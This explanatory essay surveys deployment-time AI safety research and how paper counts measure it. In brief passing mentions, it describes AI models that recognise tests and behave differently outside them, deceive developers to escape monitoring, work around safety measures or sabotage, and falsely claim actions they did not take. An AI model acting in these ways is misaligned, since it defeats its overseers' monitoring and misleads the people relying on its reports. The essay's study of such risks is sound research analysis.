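# Why machine learning research underinvests in deployment-time safety, and how to measure it

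## What deployment-time safety research covers

Deployment-time safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe while people are using them. It covers filters that screen a chatbot's answers, limits on what an AI system may do on its own, monitoring of live systems, incident reporting, and studies of how people use these products. Training models to behave safely and testing them before release are separate areas of research. Several counts of machine learning papers suggest that deployment-time safety gets much less attention than those two areas, though the counts differ on how much less.

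### From training to use

A bank's customer-service assistant illustrates the boundaries of deployment-time safety research. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that the British bank NatWest built for customers reporting fraud, scams or disputed payments. A customer types in what happened, and the assistant asks follow-up questions, classifies the case and passes it to a specialist team. It runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text to generate new text.

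NatWest's engineers used ready-made models from outside suppliers (they tried versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT) and steered them with written instructions. They trained no models themselves, so any safety the assistant gained from training came from companies the bank does not control. *Training-time safety* means changing the model itself, during training, to make it behave safely. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) defines this in terms of the model's parameters. A model M uses its parameters θ, a large set of numbers, to turn an input x into an output y. Training-time safety replaces θ with a new set θ′, so every later answer is y = M(x; θ′).

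The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Some recent work intervenes earlier, during pretraining, when the model first learns from raw text. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) inserts short reflections on safety between the sentences of that text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the usual training data so that the model starts its later training with better tendencies.

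*Pre-release testing* means evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) before a system is in use. NatWest's team ran about 3,000 cases through its assistant using simulated customers built from old telephone transcripts, had staff experts talk to it, and tested its input filters on thousands of hostile and harmless messages. The filters detected hate speech and attempts to hijack the assistant with over 98% accuracy.

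Researchers outside a bank can run tests of this kind too. *FraudBench* (2026) tests banking assistants against a fraudulent caller who adapts during the conversation, and the right outcome may be a refusal or a transfer to staff. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) scores conversations from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including one for refusing improper requests, protecting private data and checking identity. It also flags any assistant that claims to have taken an action it didn't take.

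*Deployment-time safety* covers the safeguards that operate, and the studies that researchers conduct, while a system is in real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts a system as deployed once it is at least partly in operation, so a pilot with a few hundred customers would qualify. It also explains why testing cannot end at release: the same input can produce different outputs, a controlled test leaves out most of the ways people will interact with the product, and some models can recognise a test and may behave differently outside one. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that a product usually combines several models with other software and human decisions, so a test of one model covers only part of the product.

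Work at this stage can look mundane. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service assistant whose logs feed queues for human review. The team learned from the logs that the weak point was the component that ranks retrieved documents, and adapted that component to its own field instead of moving to a larger model. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports a randomised field trial of a sales assistant that counted possible harms as well as sales. There were 0.18 complaints per 1,000 visitors with the assistant and 0.20 without it. The assistant made no unauthorised offers, while a general-purpose model in the same role made three.

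### What the safeguards do

Filtering, the most familiar deployment-time safeguard, screens the messages that go into a model, the answers that come out, or both. NatWest, for example, uses output filters to detect invented facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, rates filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks still defeat them.

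Other safeguards limit what a system can do. A bank might let its assistant look up a payment but allow only staff to reverse one. NatWest's assistant hands the conversation to a person when a customer shows signs of vulnerability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, however, that a system that cannot act directly cannot do some of the jobs people want from it. Human reviewers also tend to trust the system too much, and they cannot keep up with a chat service that has millions of users.

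Monitoring collects measurements from the running system, and Rao and colleagues sort it into six kinds. For the bank, these would cover whether the assistant still routes cases correctly, whether the service stays up, whether customers understand what they are dealing with, whether anyone is attacking the system, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects people's lives at large. This breadth matters when counting papers, because a study of server failures and a study of customers' wellbeing both qualify as monitoring but share almost no vocabulary.

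Incident reporting covers problems that monitoring caught and problems it missed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Which events are recorded depends on how an incident is defined. Under the European Union's AI Act, an event is a "serious incident" only if harm has already happened. California's SB 53 also covers some events that precede harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. AI has no widely adopted equivalent of aviation's near-miss reporting.

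The last resort is to withdraw a system, either by suspending it or by going back to an earlier version. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes suspension, withdrawal and rollback arrangements among the deployment controls to look for in national law. For NatWest, withdrawal would mean sending customers back to the older telephone menus.

### When a safeguard acts, and where the evidence comes from

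Research can count as deployment-time safety because its safeguard acts while the system is in use, rather than changing the model in training, or because its evidence comes from a system that real people were using, rather than from tests. Discussions of the field often conflate these two criteria. NatWest's filters and hand-offs act during live conversations, and Atreya and colleagues list "a deployed LLM-based triage agent" as their first contribution, so their paper meets the first criterion. It does not meet the second, because every result they report comes from simulated customers, test messages or the bank's own experts.

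A safety method can act during training or during use, and it can be tested in the laboratory or in deployment. A paper exists for every combination. *Beyond Safe Data* changes the model in training and tests it in the laboratory. On fairly small models of 1.7 billion parameters, the reflections added in training substantially cut the success rate of attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) studies a filter, which acts during use, but evaluates it on public datasets of messages labeled "safe" and "unsafe".

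*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies how a trained model behaves in real conversations. It analyses 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favourably than average. This is a problem for any company that trains on user approval, and prewritten test questions could hardly have revealed it. The study measures potential rather than actual harm because chat logs seldom show what the user did next.

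Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, examined a safeguard at work. Ash, a mental-health chatbot, has a separate classifier that looks for signs of suicide risk or self-injury. Using a language model to pick out suspect conversations and clinicians to judge them, the team audited 20,000 real sessions and confirmed 80 that the classifier had missed. In 77 of these the chatbot itself had still offered crisis resources. Clinicians also judged a random sample of 600 sessions without seeing the automatic labels; six contained such risk, and the chatbot had responded properly in all six. Six cases is a thin basis for a failure rate, and four of the six authors work for Ash's maker. Still, two published benchmarks on similar dangers could not tell the systems apart at all, since Ash and its rivals all scored close to 100%. (A benchmark is a shared task with fixed test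 data and a metric, which researchers use to rank methods.)

| | Evidence from tests | Evidence from real use |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour comes from training** | *Beyond Safe Data*: safety reflections in pretraining text | Sharma and colleagues: 1.5 million conversations with Claude |
| **Safeguard acts during use** | *Safety Reconstructed*: a filter scored on public datasets | Stamatis and colleagues: crisis safeguards audited in 20,000 sessions |

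Under the definition above, deployment-time safety covers every cell except the top left. Narrower definitions are also reasonable. Counting only papers with evidence from real use would exclude the benchmark-tested filter, and counting only safeguards that act during use would exclude the study of Claude. Some papers are also hard to place in the grid. *FraudBench*, for example, scores a whole assistant, so a good score may reflect the model's training as much as the controls around it.

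The column matters because tests can overstate how well a system performs. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran a customer-service benchmark with 451 people in place of simulated customers. The simulated customers gave all their details at once, showed little real uncertainty and seldom objected when the assistant made a mistake, so the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. NatWest's simulated customers drew on transcripts of real calls and may well be more realistic, but the result is a reason not to treat 3,000 simulated cases as a forecast of performance with real customers. Even the 451 people were paid participants playing a role, with no real problem to solve.

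An OpenAI method combines pre-release testing with deployment-time research. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real past conversations, removed the last answer and had an unreleased model write a new one. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers, then repeated the count on real traffic after release. The test runs before release, but its inputs and the check on its forecasts both come from real use. OpenAI's shorter account of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour that turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted.

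### Papers, people and money

Showing that a field neglects a topic requires some measure of effort, usually a count of papers, because papers are public, dated and easy to search. Paper counts miss what companies learn but don't publish, and companies own most deployed systems. They also give a minor paper the same weight as an influential one. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI research at five large companies and six American universities, dividing each paper among institutions by their share of its authors. The universities had more papers (3,578 to 1,527), but the companies had more citations (119,845 to 78,858).

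Deployment-time work can be a small share of papers but a large share of people. Suppose that over two years a bank employs ten engineers to study its assistant's failures and they publish one paper, while a university group of three publishes six papers on training methods. Deployment-time work then accounts for one of the seven papers (14%) but ten of the thirteen people (77%). A headcount also requires deciding how much of the engineers' time is research rather than upkeep. Measuring spending gives another result, because an audit like the one of Ash requires hours of clinicians' time and a pretraining experiment requires computing power, but each may produce a single paper. A small share on any of these measures does not by itself establish underinvestment, which means that moving some effort to the topic would raise the total value of research to society.

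A topic's small share of research does not show why researchers avoid it. The topic may bore them, they may be unable to get the data, or the work may not help them find a job. The *science of science*, the empirical study of how researchers choose topics and earn credit, tries to distinguish such causes using records of publications, citations, grants and career moves. Some of this work is descriptive. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), for instance, reviews 383 safety papers, found in a search that ended in November 2023, to see which risks they address across a system's life, from design to retirement. Causal questions are harder to answer because researchers who switch topics differ from those who stay. The most informative studies use an outside change, such as a new grant programme or the sudden release of a dataset, and compare what affected researchers did before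 and after it with what similar, unaffected researchers did over the same period.

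## What counts of published papers show

Researchers who have counted both kinds of papers find more on training-time safety than on deployment-time safety, but how much more is uncertain. Three counts from 2026 range from about 2 to 12 training papers for each deployment paper, even though all three cover the same large conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR).

### Earlier counts

The largest early count treated AI safety as a single category, so it cannot show how much of the work concerned systems in use. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained a machine learning model to identify safety articles in a huge collection of scholarly writing. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The number of safety articles grew by 312% over those years, but the rest of AI research was growing too. The field had no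 accepted definition of AI safety, so ETO chose a broad one, and the model sometimes included articles that did not belong.

Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, suspected that engineers were adding machine learning to safety-critical systems such as cars faster than anyone was checking whether it was safe. They found 140 relevant papers in 16 conferences and journals from 2015 to 2020. Of these, 74 used machine learning as a tool for safety analysis, 38 used it to design safety-critical systems, and 36 examined whether systems containing it were safe, with some papers counted in two groups. The last two counts were nearly equal, so the gap they expected was missing. It appeared when they added two transport conferences. Six years of the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium contained no papers on the safety of machine learning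 components. The result depended on which venues they searched, which is a problem for the newer counts as well.

Category labels can also make these counts misleading. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers in their review into eight types of risk, and "lack of monitoring" came second. That ranking may overstate how much researchers study the monitoring of deployed systems. The two influential papers the review lists under that heading are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which doesn't require a live system with real users.

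Other studies map how AI safety relates to AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over 80% of collaborations stay within one of the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, mapped 3,550 papers to look for problems that the fields could work on together. Much research on systems in use is labelled "ethics", so a count limited to "safety" will miss it.

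### Three counts from 2026

The widest gap comes from a count of titles. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) checked the titles of all 28,560 papers that NeurIPS (13,323), ICML (7,697) and ICLR (7,540) accepted from 2023 to 2025. They used four sets of keywords and five sorting rules to find papers on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and to separate methods applied in training from safeguards around a running system. These safeguards include filters, permission systems and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit the damage a program can do.

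Ng and colleagues found that training-time methods made up 58 to 64% of the alignment papers and deployment-time safeguards 5 to 8%. They estimate that training papers were 8 to 12 times as common, though combining the extremes of the two percentage ranges would allow anything from about 7 to 13. Training work led at every conference in every year, by varying margins. They give ranges because some of the web pages listing the papers loaded only partially, and they had to correct for the missing entries. Titles also give limited information about papers, and the count supports their argument that developers should rely less on training. Neither point makes the result wrong, but both are reasons to compare it with counts made in other ways.

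A tracker of conference papers, also from 2026, covers a longer period and uses more of each paper. It includes 55,794 accepted papers from ICLR and ICML (2019 to 2026) and NeurIPS (2019 to 2025). The tracker uses a language model to sort each paper, based on its title and abstract, into one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety class contains 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total. Its share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

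The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics. Interpretability was the largest, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs designed to fool it, had 298, and red-teaming had 286. Safeguards had 199 papers and monitoring had 53.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities. They sorted a still larger body of work: 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes from 2020 to 2025. The conferences were NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, the general AI conference AAAI, three on language processing and three on AI ethics and society. Workshops and separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks were left out. None of the safety papers they found names a Black community in its abstract.

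They also used language models, but in two passes. The first pass kept the 8,374 papers that might be about safety or ethics. The second used longer instructions and dropped papers in which the safety or ethical concern was only a side note, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time.

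Silva and Oduro used a narrow definition of safety, close to the one in leading AI companies' safety policies. It covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk from highly capable systems. They put work on the reliability of narrower or already deployed models in a separate class, and most work on privacy and on social bias in language models under ethics. Their safety total therefore excludes some deployment-time research. It includes 761 papers on interpretability, 422 on red-teaming, 398 on alignment training, 124 on safeguards and 18 on monitoring.

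### Comparing the ratios

Only Ng and colleagues published a ratio of training-time to deployment-time work. For the other two counts, the ratios below are the number of papers on alignment training divided by the number on safeguards and monitoring combined.

| Count | Papers searched | Training-time work | Deployment-time work | Training papers per deployment paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues | 28,560 titles, 2023–2025 | 58–64% of alignment papers | 5–8% of alignment papers | 8–12 |
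| Conference tracker | 55,794 titles and abstracts, 2019–2026 | 457 papers | 252 papers | about 1.8 |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 titles and abstracts, 2020–2025 | 398 papers | 142 papers | about 2.8 |

The counts agree more closely on deployment-time work than these ratios suggest. Safeguards and monitoring make up 11% of the tracker's safety papers and 6.5% of Silva and Oduro's, compared with 5 to 8% of alignment papers in the count of titles. The counts differ more on alignment training, which accounts for 20% of safety papers in the tracker and 18% in Silva and Oduro's data, about a third of the 58 to 64% that Ng and colleagues report. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how many papers deal with training and which papers are included in the total.

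Reclassifying one or two topics would not raise the ratio of training papers to deployment papers to 8. With 252 deployment papers, the tracker would need 2,016 training papers to reach that ratio, and it has only 2,328 safety papers of every kind. Scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people struggle to judge, could reasonably be counted as training-time work. That would raise the ratio to about 2.5 in the tracker and 3.6 in Silva and Oduro's data, still less than half of 8.

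The teams also searched similar sets of papers. The tracker contains 27,773 papers from the same three conferences for 2023 to 2025, close to the 28,560 whose titles Ng and colleagues checked. Much of the difference must come from how each team classified the papers, including whether it used titles or abstracts and how broadly it defined the field.

Dates may explain some of the remaining difference. The tracker has 999 safety papers from 2026, or 43% of its total, and neither of the other counts includes that year. Monitoring barely existed as a conference topic in the early years, so a later period should contain more of it. But work on alignment training and safeguards also grew as chatbots spread, so it is hard to say whether the extra year raises or lowers the ratio.

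All the ratios in the table leave out interpretability, and the two from abstracts also leave out red-teaming. Together the two topics account for 943 of the tracker's safety papers (41%) and 1,183 of Silva and Oduro's (54%). Red-teaming is mostly pre-release testing, so it belongs on neither side of the ratio. Interpretability is harder to place, because a better understanding of a model's internals might improve its training or might lead to a monitor that runs while people use the model. A ratio of 1.8 or 2.8 therefore describes only the work on alignment training, safeguards and monitoring, which together make up 30% of the safety papers in the tracker and 25% in Silva and Oduro's data.

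Silva and Oduro also use "monitoring" in a narrow sense. They group it with interpretability, which suggests that their 18 papers are mainly about watching a model's internal workings or its written reasoning. Papers on monitoring live products more broadly, such as for service failures or effects on customers, could easily be counted under reliability, ethics or general machine learning, if they appear at these conferences at all.

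Some deployment-time work clearly appears elsewhere. Research on "control" is about how to get useful work from an AI system that may be trying to get around its safety measures, while watching it for sabotage. The tracker has 9 papers on control and Silva and Oduro have 2, but *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a guide to the field's research agendas, lists 22. A topic with so few conference papers can therefore still be active. The review's lists are selective, so they shouldn't be used to calculate a topic's share of research, and they don't favour all deployment-time work (safeguards get only 6 entries).

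Deployment-time safety is a tiny share of all accepted conference papers on either count of abstracts. Safeguards and monitoring make up 0.45% of all papers in the tracker and 0.2% in Silva and Oduro's data. Alignment training is also small, at 0.8% and 0.6%. Anyone who reads that "machine learning research" neglects deployment-time safety should check whether it is being compared with other safety research or with machine learning as a whole, since every safety topic looks neglected in the second comparison.

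### Evidence from deployed systems

Counting papers by their evidence instead of their topic gives an even smaller number. Silva and Oduro recorded the kinds of evidence each paper relied on and found that, over six years, 0.8% of safety papers (fewer than 20) used evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers (about 200).

Of the safety papers, 94% used automated metrics, such as benchmark scores. Many also analysed a model's internals (38%) or designed attacks on it (21%). Data from human participants appeared in 1.1% of safety papers and 9.8% of ethics papers. Audits appeared in 0.4% of safety papers and 4.9% of ethics papers. Even among papers on safeguards, which are meant to protect people, only 8% of abstracts mention harm to people or social groups.

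The sixfold difference between the two fields partly reflects the definitions. Silva and Oduro say ethics research usually concerns systems that are in use today or could be, while their safety class centres on highly capable systems and catastrophic risks, some of which have not yet arisen. They did not record evidence types for papers in the reliability class, where a study of ordinary failures in a live product might well belong. They also worked from abstracts, so they would miss real-world logs mentioned only in a paper's main text. A count like this could include the audit of the mental-health chatbot Ash only if one of the ten conferences accepted it for its main programme.

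Even if the true share of safety papers with evidence from a deployed system were five times the 0.8% estimate, it would still be only 4%. The share is also below 5% in ethics research, which has a tradition of studying real hiring tools and medical algorithms.

Strauss and colleagues got a much higher figure for a smaller group of papers. They used two language models to search the testing and evaluation papers in their sample for records from live systems, studies of users or live monitoring. They estimated that 15 to 35% of these papers dealt substantively with what happens after release, with similar shares for companies and universities. However, the models left many papers unclassified, and the wide range shows how uncertain the sorting was. The estimate also covers only testing and evaluation papers, which are more likely to involve users than papers on training methods or interpretability.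 This rough estimate for one branch of research does not contradict the 0.8%.

### Companies and universities

Companies own the systems that people use, so one might expect them to publish more about deployment than universities do. Strauss and colleagues compared the two groups using 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. They identified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research by searching for keywords and then checking the results with a language model. Adjusted for authorship, safety and reliability research made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

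Their best-known result is that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers deal with high-risk areas of deployment. These are percentages of all generative AI papers, not just safety papers, and amount to 67 company papers and 217 university papers. They counted a paper if its title or abstract contained a word from any of eight lists, which include "clinician", "financial", "phishing", "persuasive" and "hallucinations".

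Many of the matching papers were not about safety. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones were safety papers, compared with 94% of the few papers on copyright. A method for summarising financial reports would match, but a better filter for a chatbot's answers would match only if its abstract named one of the listed risks. Across all areas, weighted by number of papers, about two-fifths of the matches were safety research. Those safety papers make up roughly 2% of all the generative AI papers in the collection, or 16% of its safety papers, so the choice of denominator greatly changes the impression of the field.

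The keyword search is more useful for comparing the two groups. Overall, the universities published 2.3 papers for each company paper. On misinformation they published 53 to the companies' 8, and on medical uses 53 to 9. On accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, the companies published nearly as many papers as the universities, 24 to 28. Their customers notice such errors quickly. Only 22 papers from either group dealt with behaviour such as flattery and persuasion, and Strauss and colleagues found none on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

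They also report that only four papers in the collection address moderation and filtering. Two of these describe using AI to review adverts for Google, which is different from screening what an AI system says to its users. The tracker lists 199 papers on safeguards. It covers every institution and a period more than a year longer, which accounts for some of the difference, but four papers still looks like an undercount for eleven of the most productive institutions in AI.

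A study's scope can exclude deployment research altogether. The earlier *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. Of these, 31 concerned better use of human feedback in training, 19 interpretability, 10 robustness and 9 safety evaluations. None concerned controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers. The study excluded research on reducing the risks of systems already in use, along with some other topics, so its percentages are not evidence that the companies ignored such research.

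Counts of what companies choose to put on their websites can also mislead. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to estimate safety's share of research from the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 posts from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Safety's share of Anthropic's output appeared to fall steadily. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program had not searched. Another commenter objected that the companies publish little of their work on improving their most advanced models, so the public record cannot show what fraction of that effort goes to safety.

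## Four ways to sort papers by topic and how far they agree

Much of the gap between the three counts from 2026 comes from how each team sorted its papers. A *classifier* is any rule or model that does this sorting. Its *sensitivity* (also called recall) is the fraction of the papers on a topic that it finds, and its *precision* is the fraction of the papers it picks that are on the topic. Making a classifier more inclusive usually raises sensitivity and lowers precision.

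Researchers mostly use four methods: keyword rules, clusters of papers that cite one another, classifiers trained on labelled examples, and language models given written definitions. An invented abstract helps to show how they differ:

> A retailer's chatbot, built on a large language model, answers 40,000 customers a month. Over six months we read samples of its conversations and compared them with the service's automatic alerts. The alerts missed a third of the conversations in which the chatbot gave wrong advice about refunds. Reading 200 conversations a week caught most of these errors within days.

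This is deployment-time safety research because the alerts operate while customers are using the chatbot and the evidence comes from real conversations. But the words "safety", "monitoring" and "deployment" don't appear in the abstract.

### Keyword rules

A keyword rule searches each paper's title, and usually its abstract, for a list of words and phrases, and returns the papers that match. The rule can require both of two terms, accept either one, exclude a term, or require two terms to appear within a few words of each other. The method is attractive largely because anyone can see why it returned a given paper.

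Strauss and colleagues began their search for safety and reliability research with 23 terms, including "control", "risk", "testing" and "trust". The list was both too narrow and too broad. It would have missed the invented abstract, which contains none of the terms, yet it matched about half of the generative AI papers, and a language model then rejected roughly two-thirds of those as off-topic. Adding "chatbot" and "conversations" would capture the invented abstract, but it would also bring in unrelated papers, such as those on making chatbots more talkative.

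The best catalogue of such failures comes from research on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims such as ending hunger and combating climate change. Several organisations have built search rules to show universities how much of their work serves each goal. Armitage, Lorenz and Mikki (2020), in *Mapping scholarly publications related to the Sustainable Development Goals*, compared rules they had written at the University of Bergen with those of the publisher Elsevier. Under Elsevier's rules, any paper that used the word "marine" counted towards the goal on ocean life. Elsevier's poverty rules listed "poverty reduction" and "poverty eradication" but missed papers that used the phrase "ending poverty". The Bergen rules also wrongly picked up cancer studies when searching for "economic" near "control".

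Keywords can work fairly well for topics with a distinctive vocabulary. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) used them to find papers that apply AI. A hand check of 100 matches found 17 that did not belong, and a second check of 100 papers found 12 that the search had missed. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) warn in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* that keyword searches take a lot of work to maintain and can become outdated. For example, a list written in 2020 would probably lack "jailbreak", now the standard word for tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules.

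### Clusters of papers that cite one another

Citation clustering starts with reference lists rather than words. An algorithm puts papers in the same cluster if they cite one another much more than they cite the rest of the literature. This produces thousands of unnamed clusters, and a researcher then has to decide which ones belong to the topic. The method can find relevant papers that use unexpected terms, if they cite or are cited by papers that use the expected ones.

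Purnell (2022), in *A comparison of different methods of identifying publications*, describes how a project called STRINGS identified climate research. It searched a large database for climate terms and noted where the matching papers fell among about 4,000 clusters. If at least 15% of a cluster's papers matched, the whole cluster counted as climate research; otherwise, the whole cluster was excluded. Purnell found one paper that was counted even though it contained none of the search terms, and another that was excluded despite having "climate change" in its abstract, because too few papers in its cluster matched.

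Suppose the invented chatbot study cites mostly work on customer service and falls into a cluster of 200 such papers. If 12 of them (6%) mention safeguards or monitoring, the 15% rule excludes the whole cluster, including those 12. If 30 (15%) do, all 200 count, though as many as 170 may have nothing to do with safety. Recent papers are also harder to cluster because few others have had time to cite them.

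ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists notable clusters of safety work on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, but none on monitoring live systems. Such research may be rare, or it may be scattered among clusters on medicine, software engineering and customer service. The clusters alone don't show which explanation is right, and Aiken and colleagues note that clusters often don't match topics.

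### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

A trained classifier needs papers already labelled as on or off the topic. A program turns each text into numbers, for example by counting its words and giving rare words more weight. It then adjusts a model until the model's predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The model gives each new paper a probability of being on the topic, and the researcher chooses a cut-off. Elsevier added such a model to its keyword rules for the UN goals and accepted only papers that the model rated at 95% or higher.

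Labelling by hand is slow, so ETO had staff label only some articles, using a written definition of AI safety. It then wrote rough rules based on keywords and other clues, such as publication year. It kept the rules that were right about at least 74% of the articles they picked, used them to label a much larger set, and trained its classifier on the result. Training can average out errors that differ from rule to rule, but it cannot correct for relevant articles that all the rules miss.

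ETO's definition explicitly includes monitoring AI systems and testing them where people use them, so the invented abstract meets it. But the model learns from labelled examples, not from the definition. If most of the positive examples are about robustness or explanation, a text full of words like "refund" and "retailer" might score 0.3 and fall below a cut-off of 0.5. Even a well-built classifier misses relevant papers. Aiken and colleagues trained one to find cybersecurity research, using the subject tags that authors give their preprints. Its precision was 0.80 and its sensitivity 0.75, so it missed a quarter of the relevant papers.

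This method works poorly for rare topics. If monitoring papers are as rare as in Silva and Oduro's data (18 in 69,290), someone labelling randomly chosen papers would have to read about 3,850 to find one example and about 385,000 to find a hundred.

### Language models given written definitions

A language model can sort papers without a large training set. The researcher writes out what belongs to the topic and what doesn't, then gives the model these instructions with a paper's title and abstract. The model generates a label, often with a short justification. Aiken and colleagues had the model first summarise each paper in a sentence and then classify the summary. For research on developing large language models, this gave a precision of 0.88 and a sensitivity of 1.0. For chip design and manufacture, the sensitivity was only 0.73, so a good result on one topic doesn't guarantee a good result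 on another.

The method's strength is that a language model can use context to tell which sense of a word applies. Silva and Oduro chose it because "alignment" can mean matching up two images or making an AI system behave as people intend, and "bias" can be statistical or social. The model could also recognise the invented abstract as a study of a live system, whatever words the abstract uses.

How the model classifies that abstract depends on the definition it is given. ETO's definition would include it. A model following Silva and Oduro's instructions would probably place it in their separate reliability class. Strauss and colleagues had a category for risks after deployment, but they described it mainly in terms of social effects and traits such as addictiveness and flattery. They put auditing under testing, and a study of wrong refund advice could easily end up there too.

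Forcing each paper into one category can also misplace papers. Strauss and colleagues did this, and several studies of flattery and persuasion were placed under alignment, which their instructions labelled "Pre-Deployment", so they had to find these papers again with a separate keyword search. When they sorted the testing papers into pre-release and post-release work, they pressed Claude to classify those it had left unclassified, and it put most of them in pre-release. An "unclear" option would have been more informative than these guesses.

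### A broad screen, then detailed coding

Silva and Oduro's checks on their two-stage sorting are the most detailed published for any of the AI counts. In the first stage, a cheap model assigned each paper to safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. They instructed it to choose safety or ethics when the category was unclear, because the second stage could remove papers wrongly kept but could not recover papers wrongly dropped.

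The second stage used a prompt of about 4,100 words, with worked examples of difficult cases. For instance, attacks that extract private data from a language model count as safety, while methods for training on private data without exposing it count as ethics. The model scored how central the safety or ethical concern was to each paper, from 1 for a side note to 3 for the primary goal, and only papers scoring 2 or 3 stayed. Running the long prompt only on papers that passed the screen cut the cost by about 81%.

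This design suits Silva and Oduro's narrow definition of safety better than it suits deployment-time safety. If the first stage puts the chatbot study in the reliability class, the study never reaches the second stage, and no one records that its evidence came from a deployed system.

To test the labels, Silva and Oduro ran the same prompts through a model from a different family, Google's Gemma 4, on samples of 400 papers for the first stage and 454 for the second. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper after the screen, and 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note. On the second question, *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.46. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect; 0.46 is conventionally called "moderate".

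### How 85% agreement can give a kappa of 0.46

The explanation is that both models kept most papers. Silva and Oduro's model passed 77% of them. Together with the agreement and the kappa, that figure implies that the second model passed about 91%. For 200 papers, the results would look like this:

| | Second model keeps | Second model drops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study's model keeps** | 153 | 1 | 154 |
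| **Study's model drops** | 29 | 17 | 46 |
| **Total** | 182 | 18 | 200 |

The models agree on 153 + 17 = 170 papers, or 85%. Now suppose that each model had handed out its labels at random, at the same rates. Both would keep a paper 0.77 × 0.91 = 70% of the time and both would drop it 0.23 × 0.09 = 2% of the time, so they would agree on 72% of papers without reading any of them. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the models actually filled:

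κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46

The table also shows that the models agree more on which papers to keep than on which to drop. They would all keep 153 of the 200 papers, but of the 47 that at least one model would drop, they agree on only 17.

Other labels in the same study also had 85% agreement but much higher kappas. Kappa was 0.70 for whether an abstract mentions harm to people, because "yes" and "no" were more evenly balanced, which lowered chance agreement. It was 0.83 for the broad topic group, because two labellers choosing at random among many groups would rarely agree. Percentage agreement therefore means little unless the reader also knows how many categories there were and how often each occurred.

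Some statisticians think kappa understates agreement when one label dominates. Gwet's AC1, an alternative, estimates chance agreement differently (about 27% here) and comes out at 0.79. The choice of formula doesn't change the 30 disagreements in the table. If the second model's labels had determined which papers stayed, the combined total of safety and ethics papers would have been about 18% larger.

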